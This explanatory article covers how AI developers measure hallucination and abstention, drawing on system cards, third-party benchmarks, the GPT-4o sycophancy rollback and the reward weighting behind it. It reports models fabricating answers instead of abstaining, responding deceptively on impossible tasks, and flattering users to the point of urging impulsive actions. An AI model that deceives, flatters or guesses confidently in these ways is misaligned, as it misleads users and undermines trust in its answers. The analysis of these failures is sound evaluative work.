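By April 2026, OpenAI was comparing models on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. For example, if a model's error rate per claim falls by 23%, from 5% to 3.85%, while its answers grow from 20 claims to 25, the share of answers with at least one error falls only from 64% to 63%, assuming errors are independent.

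OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again uses flagged conversations, and it adds a second measure of whether the model repeats the error that the user reported. OpenAI writes that Astra makes "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives the results only in a chart. It also cautions that these cases are harder than normal traffic. The set also favors new models, because OpenAI chose conversations in which its earlier models had gone wrong. A new model that made its errors in other conversations would look better on this set even if it were no more accurate overall.

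Claims for smaller models have the same limits. In May 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). OpenAI reported a smaller reduction, 37.3%, on challenging conversations that users had flagged.

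### An outside test across laboratories

Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, runs the same factual test, AA-Omniscience, on models from many developers. The blog post *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate* explains that the "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it made up an answer instead of abstaining. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. By the same definition, the SimpleQA figures above would give 100% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 thinking and 33% for GPT-5 thinking-mini.

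*Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) listed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only four points behind GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Models of similar ability can evidently differ widely in how readily they guess, which suggests that training choices matter as much as general capability.

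When Astra did not give the right answer in September, it still gave a wrong one 51% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis reports that the improvement did not reduce accuracy. This is better evidence than the flagged conversations because an outside company tested both models.

In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on a revised version of the test. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives its score as 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, and *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives its error rate. It is unclear whether the 4.2% is a share of all questions or only of those the model did not answer correctly. If the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its range suggests, both readings are possible. The model would have answered 4.2% of all questions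 wrongly under the first reading and about 1.9% under the second, and abstained on more than a third under either. Because the test was revised, these results cannot be reliably compared with Astra's 51%.

Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, a day before Gemini 4 Carbon, and GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November.

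### What the laboratories say they reward

OpenAI has been most specific about rewarding honesty when a task is impossible. It trained GPT-5 thinking on tasks with a missing image, a disabled search tool or an unsolvable coding problem, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do them. On similar tests, the model responded deceptively less often than o3: 9% against 87% of the time with missing images, 11% against 61% with broken browsing tools and 17% against 47% in coding.

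The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public set of unanswerable and badly posed questions. GPT-5 thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The other three tests closely resemble the training tasks, so the reward may have taught the model to recognise particular obstacles more than to recognise in general when it does not know something. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of this reward.

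OpenAI has disclosed much less about factual questions. According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI trained its models to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when they rely on their own knowledge, but the card does not describe the reward. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, admitting uncertainty is better than giving a confident answer that may be wrong. Astra's card reports on hallucinations but does not describe any training to reduce them.

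*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty and the reduction of hallucinations among the model's core training objectives. Anthropic's definition of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low. The summary reports that Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. The stated objective does not specify how many points an abstention earns, which was decisive in the experiments with short answers.

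### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented case of a reward going wrong in a deployed system is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

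OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.3 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.1 on feedback, the candid answer scores 0.57 and the flattering one 0.54. If a third signal gives the same scores as user feedback and also has a weight of 0.1, the primary signal's weight falls to 0.8 and the flattering answer wins by 0.58 to 0.54. Testing either addition alone would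 not have revealed the problem, because the candid answer would still have scored higher.

OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the GPT‑4o update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It had also used hallucination results mostly to track progress, and has since promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception or personality. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

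The update that OpenAI rolled back is good evidence that a developer can add a plausible reward, pass its own tests and still harm a product at very large scale. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-rating reward, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and the rollback removed all the changes together.

Flattery is a different fault from factual error. "What a brave decision" is flattery, but VeriScore would leave it out because it contains no checkable claim, while a wrong date for a Nobel Prize is an error without being flattery. The two overlap when a user states something false and the model agrees. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as one of the reward signals for GPT-5. In a test on fixed conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5 main. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% in conversations with free users and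 by 75% in conversations with paying users.

Making a model less flattering does not guarantee that it becomes more accurate. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less ingratiating. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. On HealthBench, the average answer became 12% shorter and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. The update changed both tone and length, so either could have reduced accuracy, as could a change OpenAI did not mention.

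### Why the figures fit several explanations

The reward could account for much of this record. Small models trained on mathematics and rewarded only for correct answers stop refusing to answer, and o3 abstained less than o1. GPT-5 made fewer errors than o3 after OpenAI had rewarded it for admitting failure. But OpenAI could also have reduced errors with better pretraining text or different supervised examples. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, the supervised stage changed some scores far more than reinforcement learning did. Model size also matters, and OpenAI expects small models such as o4-mini to hallucinate more because they know less.

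Search cannot explain why GPT-5 thinking made fewer errors than o3 when neither model could search. Abstention explains nearly all of GPT-5 thinking-mini's advantage over o4-mini on SimpleQA, but much less of GPT-5 thinking's advantage over o3 on ChatGPT conversations, where it made almost as many correct claims as o3. However, a model can also abstain in a long answer by leaving out doubtful details, and a count of correct claims only partly captures this.

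Comparing two releases cannot show how much of the difference in accuracy each remaining explanation accounts for, because the reward, the data and the size of the model may all have changed between them. A larger test would measure the difference more precisely but would not separate these effects.

To judge how training affected a model's factual accuracy, outsiders would need to know what changed, and developers seldom tell them. OpenAI's system cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Astra describe its reinforcement learning in almost the same few sentences, none of which gives reward weights. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company 0 for disclosing how it acquires its training data. Even full access may not be enough without controlled comparisons, since OpenAI itself could not explain why o3 made more false claims than o1.
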